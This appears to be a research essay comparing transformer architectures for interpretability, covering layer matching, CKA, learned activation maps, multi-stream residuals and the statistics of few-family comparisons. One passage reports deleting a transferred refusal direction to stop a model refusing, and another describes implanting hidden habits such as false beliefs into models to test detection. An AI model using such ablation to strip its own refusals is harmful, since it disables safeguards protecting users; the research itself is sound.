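The step count gives the lowest layer number, but it applies only to chains that alternate between attention and MLPs. Parallel blocks don't delay a chain made only of attention heads, so the answer for that chain would be layer 14. The step count also fails near the output, where it pairs GPT-J's last layer with Llama's layer 14, even though Llama has 18 more blocks after that.

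Matching by number has a milder version of this problem, since Llama's last four layers get no counterpart. Matching by fractional depth aligns the first and last layers of both models, but it assumes that the models spread their work over depth in the same way. That assumption may be wrong for early layers. Words split into four fragments reached Busigin and Pinter's threshold at layer 5 in both GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, which also has 32 blocks, so there the layers match by number. The later stages that Lad and colleagues describe, however, begin at similar fractional depths in models with very different numbers of layers. If early steps need a fixed number of blocks regardless of the model's depth, no single rule will suit every layer.

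### Looking for a landmark

Researchers can match layers by function instead of by counting, for example by pairing the first layer in each model where a probe can read a certain property. The match holds only for that property, and using another property may give different pairs.

The landmark can also move when the measurement changes. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave the 64-block model Qwen3.6-27B passages in 20 languages and used a method related to the logit lens to measure how highly each layer ranked the name of the passage's language. The name ranked higher when the task required the model to identify the language. In the same activations, this effect peaked at layer 26 on a percentile scale and at layer 41 on a logarithmic one. The percentile scale barely separates first place from 25th in a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, so it flattens the curve where the effect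 is largest.

*MENTIS* (2026) locates the depth at which a measure of the changes caused by alignment training is highest, and this landmark varies among models with 32 blocks. The peak was on average at layer 29.6 in OLMo 2 7B, 30.1 in Tülu 3 8B, 20.3 in Llama 3.1 8B and 14.2 in Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the differences to architecture, but that can't explain the gap between Tülu and Llama, because Tülu 3 8B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and has the same blocks. In Llama, the peak also varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of 13.4 layers.

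### A patching window at 60% depth

A causal landmark is the range of layers where patching transfers a piece of information without disrupting the rest of the computation. Mazaheri looked for such a range using prompts that contain a passage and a table assigning a symbol to each of four languages. The model has to answer with the symbol for the passage's language.

Mazaheri replaced the residual stream at the last 12 tokens with activations from a second prompt, which had a passage in another language and a different table. If the patch transfers only the language, the model should look up the new language in the original prompt's table and give a symbol that doesn't appear in the second prompt. A layer counted as usable if the model gave this symbol clearly more often than the other wrong symbols and its accuracy stayed reasonably high.

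| Model | Blocks | Accuracy without patching | Usable layers | Fractional depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 94% | 36–42 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62 | 97% | 37 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 61% | none | – |

Accuracy matters because a patch can look successful while destroying the computation. At layer 37 of Gemma 4, the predicted symbol appeared 11 to 17 percentage points more often than the average wrong one, and accuracy was still around 75%. At layer 40, the gap was 55 to 65 points, but accuracy was only 9% to 15%. Mazaheri therefore does not count layer 40 as evidence that the patch transferred the language.

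Mazaheri concludes that the window falls at the same fractional depth in two architectures, Gemma and Qwen. This is true, but Gemma has 62 blocks and Qwen has 64, so matching layers by number or by how many blocks remain works equally well. Gemma's layer 37 lies within Qwen's range of 36 to 42, and the number of blocks after it, 25, lies within Qwen's range of 22 to 28.

Llama 3.1 8B has half as many blocks, so testing it could have distinguished between the rules, but it didn't solve the task well enough. After patching, accuracy was 34% or less at every layer with a clear effect. Mazaheri treats this as a limit of the test, not as evidence that Llama has no such window. The Qwen and Gemma results agree even though Qwen3.6-27B, unlike Gemma, uses standard attention only in every fourth block.

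### Comparing the activations

Researchers can compare all of the activations two layers produce for the same prompts, rather than a single property. Coordinates don't correspond between models, so similarity measures compare how each layer arranges the prompts relative to one another.

The most common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For n prompts, let X be the matrix of one layer's activations, with a row for each prompt and a column for each coordinate, and let Y be the same for a layer of the other model. After subtracting the mean from each column,

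CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This is the cosine similarity between two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which list the dot products between every pair of prompts in each model. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a model's stream or multiplying it by a constant leaves the score unchanged, so GPT-J's longer vectors make no difference.

Stretching a single coordinate does change it. Take four prompts and three properties that each split them in half:

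a = (1, 1, −1, −1), b = (1, −1, 1, −1), c = (1, −1, −1, 1)

Suppose each model has only two coordinates, and each coordinate records one property:

| First model | Second model | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | a, b | 1 |
| a, b | 10a, b | 0.71 |
| a, b | a, c | 0.5 |
| 10a, b | 10a, c | 0.9999 |

In the second row, both models contain the same information, but the score drops because one coordinate is ten times as large. In the last row, the models share only one of their two properties but still get an almost perfect score, because that property dominates both. This concern is realistic because one coordinate dominates the stream in Qwen2.5-7B.

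Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, used a different measure to compare every layer of 24 models. For each of 2,048 web texts, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations at a given layer, then counted how many of these neighbours two layers had in common. Layers at similar fractional depths shared more neighbours than other layers did, and the pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models. The models came from five developers, including the Technology Innovation Institute, whose first Falcon models have parallel blocks, so the pattern may hold across both block designs.

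Fractional depth only approximately predicts which layers correspond. For one text, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Fractional depth pairs Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13 instead. Nearer the output, Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 shared six neighbours, and fractional depth predicts nearly the same pairing, with Gemma's layer 39. Wolfram and Schein chose these layers as an illustration, so Gemma's layer 13 might also have shared many neighbours with Llama's layer 10. They conclude that models go through a similar sequence of arrangements, which each architecture stretches in some places and compresses in others.

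### When similarity is misleading

Usama and Chang, whose head-removal result was affected by mislabelled models, used CKA to compare models on 800 reasoning problems. They studied 16 models and divided each at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Across the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models, average similarity was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang infer that findings about how models process their input should transfer between architectures, while findings about late layers probably won't.

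Other measurements don't show such a collapse. The same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, without explaining how this fits with 0.274. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared 136 pairs of models at equal fractional depths. The average CKA was 0.87 a quarter of the way through, 0.85 at 90% of the depth and 0.76 at the last block.

Similarity seems to fall with depth, by an amount that depends on the measure. Armstrong and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which correlates the distances between prompts in one model with those in the other, and found that the score fell from 0.77 to 0.48. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) also reports an overall decline by this method. Usama and Chang don't specify how they paired layers within each stage, which could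 matter because the dividing point differs between models. The evidence therefore supports a gradual decline better than a sudden one.

Usama and Chang's baseline is a stronger reason for caution, because models with random weights had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained models (0.612). Two models can evidently score high without having learned anything, because they share the general transformer design and receive the same prompts. Usama and Chang warn that much of the similarity between models is architectural. They also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), so a high score doesn't mean that two models solve a task in the same way.

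When matching layers between models, the differences between CKA scores matter more than how high the scores are. If layer 14 of one model scores 0.90 with layer 16 of another and 0.89 with each of that model's remaining layers, CKA gives almost no reason to pair layer 14 with layer 16 in particular.

### Training a map between layers

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) compared several rules for matching layers in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. They used seven models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of the 42 ordered pairs of models, they trained a network to reconstruct one model's activations at every layer from those of the other.

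For each target layer, their own method learns to weight all the source layers according to the prompt, and takes the weighted average of their activations. A second part, shared by all layers, then converts the result into the target model's coordinates. To test other rules, the researchers kept this second part and replaced the learned weights with fixed ones. The table shows a retrieval score, R@1, where 1 is perfect.

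| Rule for choosing source layers | Models of similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the end | 0.716 | 0.759 | – |
| Fractional depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| CKA | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 |
| Learned weights | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |

Fractional depth and distance from the end did about equally well, and both clearly beat CKA. The CKA rule may have been at a disadvantage because it converts all the similarities into weights with a softmax instead of selecting the most similar layer. If two layers score 0.95 and 0.80, an ordinary softmax gives the first only 1.16 times the weight of the second, so the result is close to an average over the whole model.

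The learned weights mostly match early layers with early layers and late layers with late ones. But each target layer draws on several neighbouring source layers, and restricting it to one worsened every retrieval score. Sudakov and colleagues take this as evidence that layers correspond many-to-many. Another explanation is that several noisy predictors usually predict better together than one does alone. Neighbouring layers contain mostly the same running total, so averaging them could improve the reconstruction even if one of them was the true counterpart.

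### Carrying a direction into another model

Armstrong and colleagues tested whether tools built from one model's activations, such as steering vectors and probes, also work in other models. They used 110 ordered pairs of models, drawn from 11 chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters in five families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Mistral).

For each pair, they recorded both models' activations for the same unlabelled prompts, at the last token and at the same fractional depth, and scaled each vector to length 1. They then fitted a linear map from the source model's vectors to the target's. They built a direction in the source model from labelled examples, sent it through the map and used it in the target:

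- The refusal direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. The researchers added it to the target's stream and counted how many harmless requests the target refused.
- The correctness direction separates right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers used it to pick answers on two tests, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA.
- The sentiment direction separates positive from negative film reviews.

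The measure of success was recovery, which is the carried direction's effect as a percentage of the effect of the target model's own direction. A recovery of 100% means that the two directions worked equally well. Recovery can be negative for correctness if the target model picks worse answers with the carried direction than without it.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
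|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions from nine areas | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions plus unlabelled task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Target's own direction, for comparison | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.5% |

In the controls, random directions, including random source directions sent through the same map, recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect and left sentiment accuracy near chance, so an arbitrary vector does not produce these effects. When the map included task prompts, refusal transferred equally well within and between model families.

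Transfer depends on the prompts because a map can't learn about directions in which its training data don't vary. The researchers used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Along each main direction of variation in the data, the map keeps a share s/(s + λ), where s is the amount of variation and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, it keeps 90% of a direction with s = 9 but only 9% of one with s = 0.1. Maths problems presumably differ very little in harmfulness, so a map fitted on them almost erases the refusal direction.

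This also explains why recovery on ARC was only 16%, even though the ordinary questions included 600 from ARC. The correctness direction applies to a question together with a candidate answer, but the map was fitted on questions alone. More generally, maps fitted on one subject area predicted activations in another less accurately than the second area's average activation did.

The 102% for refusal is weaker evidence of a shared format than it looks. A linear map that fits harmful and harmless prompts well will send the difference between the two groups in the source to the corresponding difference in the target, which is the target's own refusal direction. This could happen even if the models had little else in common. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the map saves no labelling here, since 16 prompts of each kind are enough to build a direction in the target that recovers 97%. The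 54% from ordinary questions is better evidence, because nobody chose those prompts to differ in harmfulness.

The case for carrying directions between models is stronger for correctness. On ARC, the target model's unlabelled activations gave no useful direction, while the carried direction recovered 88%.

Removing refusal worked less well than adding it. Deleting one transferred direction from the target model's residual stream at every block recovered 82%. Fitting a separate map for each block raised recovery to 101% of what the target's own separate directions achieved. A direction estimated at one depth evidently doesn't exactly match refusal at other depths.

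Phi-3-mini was an exception. It still refused 88% of harmful prompts after the researchers removed a single direction carried over from another model, but only 12% after they removed its own. Its own direction also failed when they computed it from vectors scaled to length 1, so the scaling probably caused the failure.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) seems to contradict these results. It tested linear maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B at several depths, and only maps at the final blocks produced correct answers. Maps at intermediate layers fitted their training examples almost perfectly but scored 0%. However, the maps had to do different things in the two studies. Armstrong and colleagues' maps explained only about 47% of the variation in the target's activations at half depth, which can be enough to carry one well-covered direction but not to replace a whole activation.

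### A direction can transfer when a layer number doesn't

Armstrong and colleagues always matched layers by fractional depth, using 50% for most refusal experiments and 75% for correctness and sentiment. They didn't compare this with other ways of matching layers, so their results don't establish that the middle of one model corresponds to the middle of another. A fitted map may also work almost as well from a neighbouring layer, which would hide a small mismatch.

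Their search for a suitable steering depth shows how far layer numbers can diverge. They added each model's own refusal direction at three depths and recorded the highest refusal rate on harmless requests:

| Model | Blocks | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 38% | 88% | 41% |
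| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B both have 80 sequential blocks, so all four counting rules pair layer 40 with layer 40. Steering at that layer made Llama refuse 88% of harmless requests and Qwen none. The researchers moved the experiment to layer 60 for Qwen, where carried-over directions worked about as well as Qwen's own. The finding that refusal has a direction therefore transferred between these models, but the choice of layer 40 for steering it did not.

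The five families cover only some of the designs that change what an activation means. Only Gemma 2 normalises sublayer outputs, and this doesn't seem to have been an obstacle. When the map was fitted on ordinary questions, Gemma 2 2B had the highest refusal recovery of any target (81%) and Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest (12%). The study doesn't include OLMo 2 or any models with parallel blocks or a mixture of experts, so we don't know whether directions would transfer equally well to GPT-J or Qwen3-30B-A3B.

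### Models with several residual streams

Every rule so far assumes that a model has one vector per token at layer l. Models with *hyper-connections* have several, called streams, and each sublayer reads a mixture of them. With the streams as the rows of a matrix X, one sublayer f updates them as follows:

X′ = MX + w f(rX)

The weights r mix the streams into a single input for the sublayer, and the weights w determine how much of the sublayer's output goes to each stream. The matrix M mixes the streams with one another. In a variant called manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), every row and column of M sums to one, which keeps the streams from growing too large.

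Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses mHC. They also describe *attention residuals*, used in Kimi K3, where each sublayer computes its own weighted average of the embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs. An output from block 3 can then have a large weight in block 20 and almost none in block 21, so there is no running total to read between those two blocks.

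In an mHC model, we can still construct one. Because the columns of M sum to one, mixing leaves the sum of the streams unchanged. If s is this sum, then

s′ = s + (w₁ + w₂ + … ) f(rX)

so s is a running total in which each write has its own weight. But no sublayer has to read s. Two sets of streams can have the same sum and still give the next sublayer different inputs, so a probe trained on s could miss information that the model uses.

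Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained an mHC model with four streams and 781 million parameters for *Ablate and Rescue*, which appears to be the first causal study of such a model. They set two streams to zero at one layer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then restored one of the two streams and measured how much of that change this reversed, averaged over layers.

| Streams set to zero | Damage repaired by restoring the first | Damage repaired by restoring the second |
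|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

Streams 0 and 2 could largely replace each other. Stream 1 was less useful than each stream it was paired with, including stream 3, even though streams 1 and 3 had fairly similar activations by CKA. Peng and colleagues conclude that similar streams are not necessarily interchangeable.

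Patching stream 0 or 2 alone affected predictions more than patching stream 1 or 3 alone, and stream 2 kept a strong influence into the middle layers. A result for layer 12 of this model could therefore depend on which stream the researcher patched.

The results come from one small model, which recalled too few facts for the researchers to repeat the factual-recall experiments done on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Only 65 of 21,919 prompts passed their check. They also kept the mixing weights fixed at their original values during the ablations, whereas the model would normally recompute them from the altered streams.

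## What can a few model families show about architecture?

Most comparisons of transformer designs cover between two and six model families, and Peng and colleagues studied a single model with several residual streams. From samples this small, researchers sometimes conclude that a finding is general because it held in every family they tested, or that a design feature causes a difference because only the families with that feature show it. The evidence for generality is weak, and the evidence for a cause is even weaker because families differ in many ways at once.

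### How much agreement proves

Suppose a finding holds in a share p of all model families, and researchers test n families drawn at random. The finding holds in all n with probability pⁿ. If that probability is below 5%, we can exclude this value of p with 95% confidence. A perfect record in n families therefore excludes every p below 0.05^(1/n):

| Successes | Excluded rates |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | below 5% |
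| 2 of 2 | below 22% |
| 3 of 3 | below 37% |
| 6 of 6 | below 61% |
| 12 of 12 | below 78% |
| 29 of 29 | below 90% |

A finding that fails in most model families could still hold in all three families tested. A single failure also weakens the evidence considerably, because five successes out of six rule out only success rates below 42%.

*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced where models process a general rule when the prompt gives it as a formula, a description or a specific instance. In Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, formulas and descriptions had their largest effect in earlier layers, and instances in middle layers. The three models come from only two families, so their agreement rules out only the possibility that fewer than 22% of model families show this pattern.

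Even that figure holds only if families are independent random draws, and they are not. Developers train on much of the same web text and copy each other's designs. Llama, Qwen and Mistral all use sequential pre-norm blocks, rotary position encoding and grouped-query attention. A finding that depends on any of these features is more likely to hold in Qwen if it holds in Llama. Researchers also tend to choose popular open models that their software supports. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) points out that the field has no clear principles for choosing a representative sample of language models.

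Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this problem. If r is the correlation between the outcomes in any two families, n families carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, six families count as 1.7 and twelve as 1.8, and no number of families counts as more than two. The right value of r is unknown and probably varies between findings.

Models of different sizes within one family are even more closely related, because they share a tokeniser, training data and most of the training recipe. Testing them can show whether a finding depends on size, but replicating it in eight sizes of Qwen is little evidence that it holds in Llama.

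Counting pairs of models can make a sample look larger than it is. Usama and Chang report that similarity fell by more than 0.40 after their dividing point in 89 of 91 pairs, but the pairs come from 14 models in eight families, and four of the 14 are Qwen models. Similarly, Armstrong and colleagues transferred directions between 110 ordered pairs of models from five families. Success in all five families would exclude success rates below 55%.

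### Differences between models with the same design

Before researchers attribute a difference to architecture, they need to know how much models with the same architecture differ. Trott measured this for attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token. He used four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained nine times with only the random seed changed.

Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through each model at 16 points in training and calculated, for every head, the average share of attention from a token to the one just before it. Strong previous-token heads appeared at about the same time in all the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their positions varied much more, between seeds and especially between sizes.

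So if a head sits in layer 3 of one model and layer 5 of another, the difference may be due to chance. To find out, researchers would need to train each design with several random seeds. Trott also recommends specifying what should match between two models. Two heads can perform the same function, or appear at the same time in training, without being in the same layer.

The method of analysis can make an even larger difference. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitKIT, a library for finding circuits, the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. The paper compared six methods on the smallest GPT-2, using the task of completing a sentence with the indirect object. Earlier researchers had identified 15 attention heads that matter for this task.

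One method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate how much patching each connection would change the answer. Its top 15 components included nine of the 15 known heads. Another method, CD-T, tracks how much each component contributes as information passes forward through the model. Its top 15 components were 12 MLPs and three heads, none of which were among the known heads.

Both circuits reproduced the model's behaviour well. With every component outside the circuit set to zero, the CD-T circuit scored 1.00 and the EAP-IG circuit 0.70, where 1 is the full model's performance. Changing the method therefore changed the components identified as most important from attention to MLPs, within one model and one task.

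### Six families with overlapping designs

Seth and colleagues also ran EAP-IG on six model families. Their appendix lists some of the models' design features, and the table adds others from earlier sections. The table marks Pythia and Phi-2 as probably using multi-head attention.

| Model | Block | Position encoding | Attention heads | Normalises sublayer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | sequential | learned | multi-head | no |
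| Pythia-1.4B | parallel | rotary | probably multi-head | no |
| Phi-2 | parallel | rotary | probably multi-head | no |
| Llama 3.2 1B | sequential | rotary | grouped-query | no |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | sequential | rotary | grouped-query | no |
| Gemma 2 2B | sequential | rotary | grouped-query | yes |

The six models have only four combinations of these features. If Pythia and Phi-2 are multi-head, they differ from Llama and Qwen in both block design and attention heads, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of these features. Comparing them with GPT-2 doesn't help, because GPT-2 also encodes position differently. GPT-2 is the only model with learned positions, so anything unusual about its training could look like an effect of position encoding.

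Gemma 2 differs from Llama and Qwen in only one column of the table, which leaves out a lot. For example, Gemma 2 also limits the size of its logits, and all three families have different training data and tokenisers.

Seth and colleagues tested each model on the indirect-object task and on a task called Greater-Than, in which a model has to complete a date range with a later year. They kept the 70% of heads and MLPs that EAP-IG ranked highest and measured how well these components reproduced the model's behaviour:

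F = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the model's preference for the correct answer. *Clean* is for the full model on the original prompt, *corrupted* is for the full model on the altered prompt, and *circuit* is for the run with only the chosen components intact. In the patching test, the other components receive activations from the corrupted prompt. In the ablation test, the researchers set those components' outputs to zero.

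| Model | Indirect object: patching | Indirect object: ablation | Greater-Than: patching | Greater-Than: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

All 12 patching scores are at least 0.91, but they aren't independent because the two tasks share the same six models. Keeping 70% of the components also makes the test fairly easy. On the indirect-object task, Gemma's circuit did only 1.2 times as well as a random selection of the same size, although Llama's did 7.2 times as well.

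The search found similar circuits when Seth and colleagues repeated it on different samples of prompts. Pairs of circuits for the same model and task shared an average of 80% to 92% of their combined components, while two random selections of 70% of the components would share about 54% (0.49 / 0.91). But Seth and colleagues didn't compare where the circuits lie in the six models, so the results don't show that similar components occupy similar layers.

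The ablation scores differ much more, but architecture doesn't clearly explain why. Llama and Qwen match in every column of the first table, yet their scores on the indirect-object task differ by 0.45. Pythia and Phi-2 also match in every column, and their scores differ by 0.46. Both differences are nearly twice as large as the one between the block designs, where the two parallel models average 0.77 and the four sequential ones 0.52.

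Output normalisation could contribute to Gemma's low score, because setting some heads to zero rescales the others. However, Llama has no output normalisation and scores almost as low, and Gemma scores 0.86 on Greater-Than. Neither result fits an explanation based on output normalisation alone.

### Does Qwen recall facts differently?

Factual recall is a more direct test of an architectural explanation. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that GPT and Llama models recall facts mainly in early MLPs, while Qwen models rely more on early attention. They attribute the difference to architecture.

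The study covers 17 models from only four pretrained families: GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama and Qwen. Its four DeepSeek models are Llama or Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. Eight of the 17 models are Qwen or based on Qwen.

For each model, they selected 100 facts that it could complete correctly. As Meng and colleagues had done with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they added noise to each fact's subject and restored the original output of one sublayer at a time. At the last token of the subject, early MLPs had the strongest effect in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek's version of it, early attention had a notably strong effect, concentrated in a single layer.

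They then repeated Meng and colleagues' freezing test on the most important attention or MLP layers to see whether these were necessary. The table shows how much of the restored effect freezing them removed.

| Model | Strongest early effect when restored | Lost without attention | Lost without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLPs | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MLPs | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | attention | 8% | 84% |
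| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | attention | −0.1% | 84% |

By this measure, Qwen and Llama hardly differ, because both depend heavily on MLPs and very little on attention. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates the role of attention, since information can take another route when they block one layer.

They therefore ran a third test, in which they set either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero across five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions were close in meaning to words that Wikipedia associates with the subject. This count fell substantially in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B when they removed early MLPs, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek version when they removed early attention.

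The first two tests don't necessarily conflict. Early attention could deliver information about the subject that later MLPs need to recall the fact. Restoring attention's output would then have a large effect, and the model would still fail without its MLPs. The results are good evidence that early attention contributes more in these Qwen models, but they don't show that Qwen stores facts there. In their appendix, Choe and colleagues describe early attention and MLPs as working jointly in Qwen.

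The results also don't divide neatly by family. Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention in the third test, as Qwen did. Early attention had a strong effect in GPT-2 Large in the restoration test, and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen gave inconsistent results.

Other studies partly support the contrast. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) also found that early attention, alongside the MLPs, plays an important role in Qwen2.5-7B. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) found that blocking MLPs in Gemma 2 2B had a larger effect than blocking attention, and that the gap was largest in layers 3 to 10.

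*Moir* (2026) traced MLPs in newer models and found the sharpest concentration in Qwen3-8B, with a peak at layer 14 of 36. Llama 3.1 had the earliest peak, and the effect was most spread out in OLMo 2. This tracing doesn't measure how much attention contributes, but it is another reason not to assume that Qwen models use attention instead of MLPs.

### Which explanations remain

If the difference between Qwen and the other families is real, the comparison rules out several simple explanations. Choe and colleagues considered most of those in the table, but I disagree with them about vocabulary size.

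| Possible cause | Evidence | Could it explain the difference alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | Llama and Qwen both use it | no |
| Block order, rotary positions or placement of normalisation | the same in Llama and Qwen | no |
| Number of layers | GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-14B both have 48 | no |
| Width of the MLP | early attention at 8,960 and 13,824 neurons; early MLPs at 6,400, 8,192 and 14,336 | no |
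| Total number of heads | early attention at 336 and 1,920; early MLPs at 512, 1,024 and 1,200 | no |
| Subjects with several tokens | Qwen's pattern remains with one-token subjects | no |
| Vocabulary size or tokeniser | all Qwen vocabularies are larger than those of GPT-2 XL and Llama | possibly |
| Number of query heads per key-value head | higher in Qwen than in Llama | possibly |
| Training data and recipe | different in every family | possibly |

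The comparison by Choe and colleagues doesn't rule out vocabulary size as the whole explanation. They argue that it does, because Llama behaves like GPT-2 even though its vocabulary is close in size to Qwen's. But the Llama models they compare have 128,256 tokens and the Qwen models have at least 151,936. All the models with more than 150,000 tokens rely more on early attention, and the rest rely on early MLPs. Still, it would be surprising if a difference of less than 20% changed how a model recalls facts.

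Treating grouped-query attention as a yes-or-no feature also hides how many query heads share each key-value head. The number is four in Llama 3.2 1B, six in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in Qwen2.5-7B, so more sharing could still contribute to dependence on early attention. Llama 3.2 3B is some evidence against this, because it depended on early attention in the third test even though it has only three query heads per key-value head.

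The test with one-token subjects shows that Qwen's early attention does more than join the parts of a subject's name. When the subject is a single token, the noisy and original runs are identical at every earlier token, so attention's output at the subject can differ only because the subject's own vector differs. Early attention must therefore be using that vector, either copying it or using it to determine what to read from earlier tokens.

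DeepSeek trained versions of both Llama and Qwen further, and these generally kept the original model's pattern. The patterns therefore probably come from the design or original training of the two families, not from DeepSeek's later training.

The noise that Choe and colleagues used to corrupt their prompts may have exaggerated the difference between Qwen and the other three families, as it did the peaks in Zhang and Nanda's study of GPT-2 XL. They could check this by repeating the comparison, replacing each prompt's subject with another one instead of adding noise. With only four families, a design feature can also match the difference by chance. A yes-or-no feature assigned to the families by coin toss would separate Qwen from the other three with a probability of 1 in 8, so a researcher who checked ten such features would expect at least one match.

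### Changing the base model from OLMo to Gemma

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem in separating architecture from training. It tested how easily interpretability methods can uncover a habit that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. The researchers used seven training methods to teach OLMo 2 1B three harmless habits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They then repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 1B.

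A model that shows a habit more often may be easier to diagnose, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions of a habit appeared about equally often. They compared OLMo and Gemma using two interpretability methods. One uses activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other steers the model with the average difference between its activations before and after the habit was added.

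The ranking of the training methods was largely similar in OLMo and Gemma for the Italian food habit, substantially different for cake baking, and mixed for submarines. But in both models, a habit was usually hardest or second hardest to detect when the researchers mixed it into a realistic post-training dataset.

OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 differ in training data and tokeniser as well as architecture, so the experiment shows only that the base model matters, although Szablewski and colleagues describe this as an effect of architecture. Training had a large effect even within a single architecture. Oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time when the researchers trained it into the model directly, but only 16.3% when the model learned it by imitating another model's answers.

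Chance probably doesn't explain the changed rankings. When the researchers trained OLMo on the cake-baking data in three different orders, most scores barely changed. But this habit was hard to detect with any method, so the scores had little room to vary.

### Training matched pairs

The clearest way to isolate the effect of a design feature is to train two models that differ only in that feature. Developers already do this when choosing a design. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares several arrangements of attention layers in mixture-of-experts models with about 30 billion parameters, each trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. The comparison uses benchmark scores, but researchers could run probes and patching experiments on such models.

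Some matched pairs already have layerwise measurements. Kim, Lee and colleagues measured how the stream's variance grows with depth in models that differed only in where they normalise. This is good evidence about the scale of activations, but it doesn't show where any particular computation happens.

Most comparisons of parallel and sequential blocks concern speed or loss. Black and colleagues, for example, cite similar loss curves for the two designs early in training. Comparing the layers where matched parallel and sequential models recall facts or join word fragments would be more informative here, but no well-known study seems to have done this.

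Such a study would need more than one model of each design. If design had no effect and there were one model of each, the parallel model would still recall facts later than the sequential one half the time. With three of each, all three parallel models would recall facts later than all three sequential ones only 1 time in 20 by chance, because there are 20 ways to choose which three of six come last. Training all six would take about 65 days on the server that Kim, Na and colleagues used for their 36-block models.

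### Converting an existing model

Converting a trained model takes less compute than training two from scratch. A researcher makes two copies, changes the design of one, and trains both further on the same data. The researcher needs the unchanged copy because the extra training alone could change a finding.

Ainslie and colleagues converted multi-head attention to grouped-query attention by averaging the key and value matrices of the heads in each group, then training the model for another 5% of its original compute. Averaging can erase information at first. If one head copies a number s and another copies −s, their average is zero, so the shared head copies nothing. Further training has to repair this, and the repair could change what the layer does.

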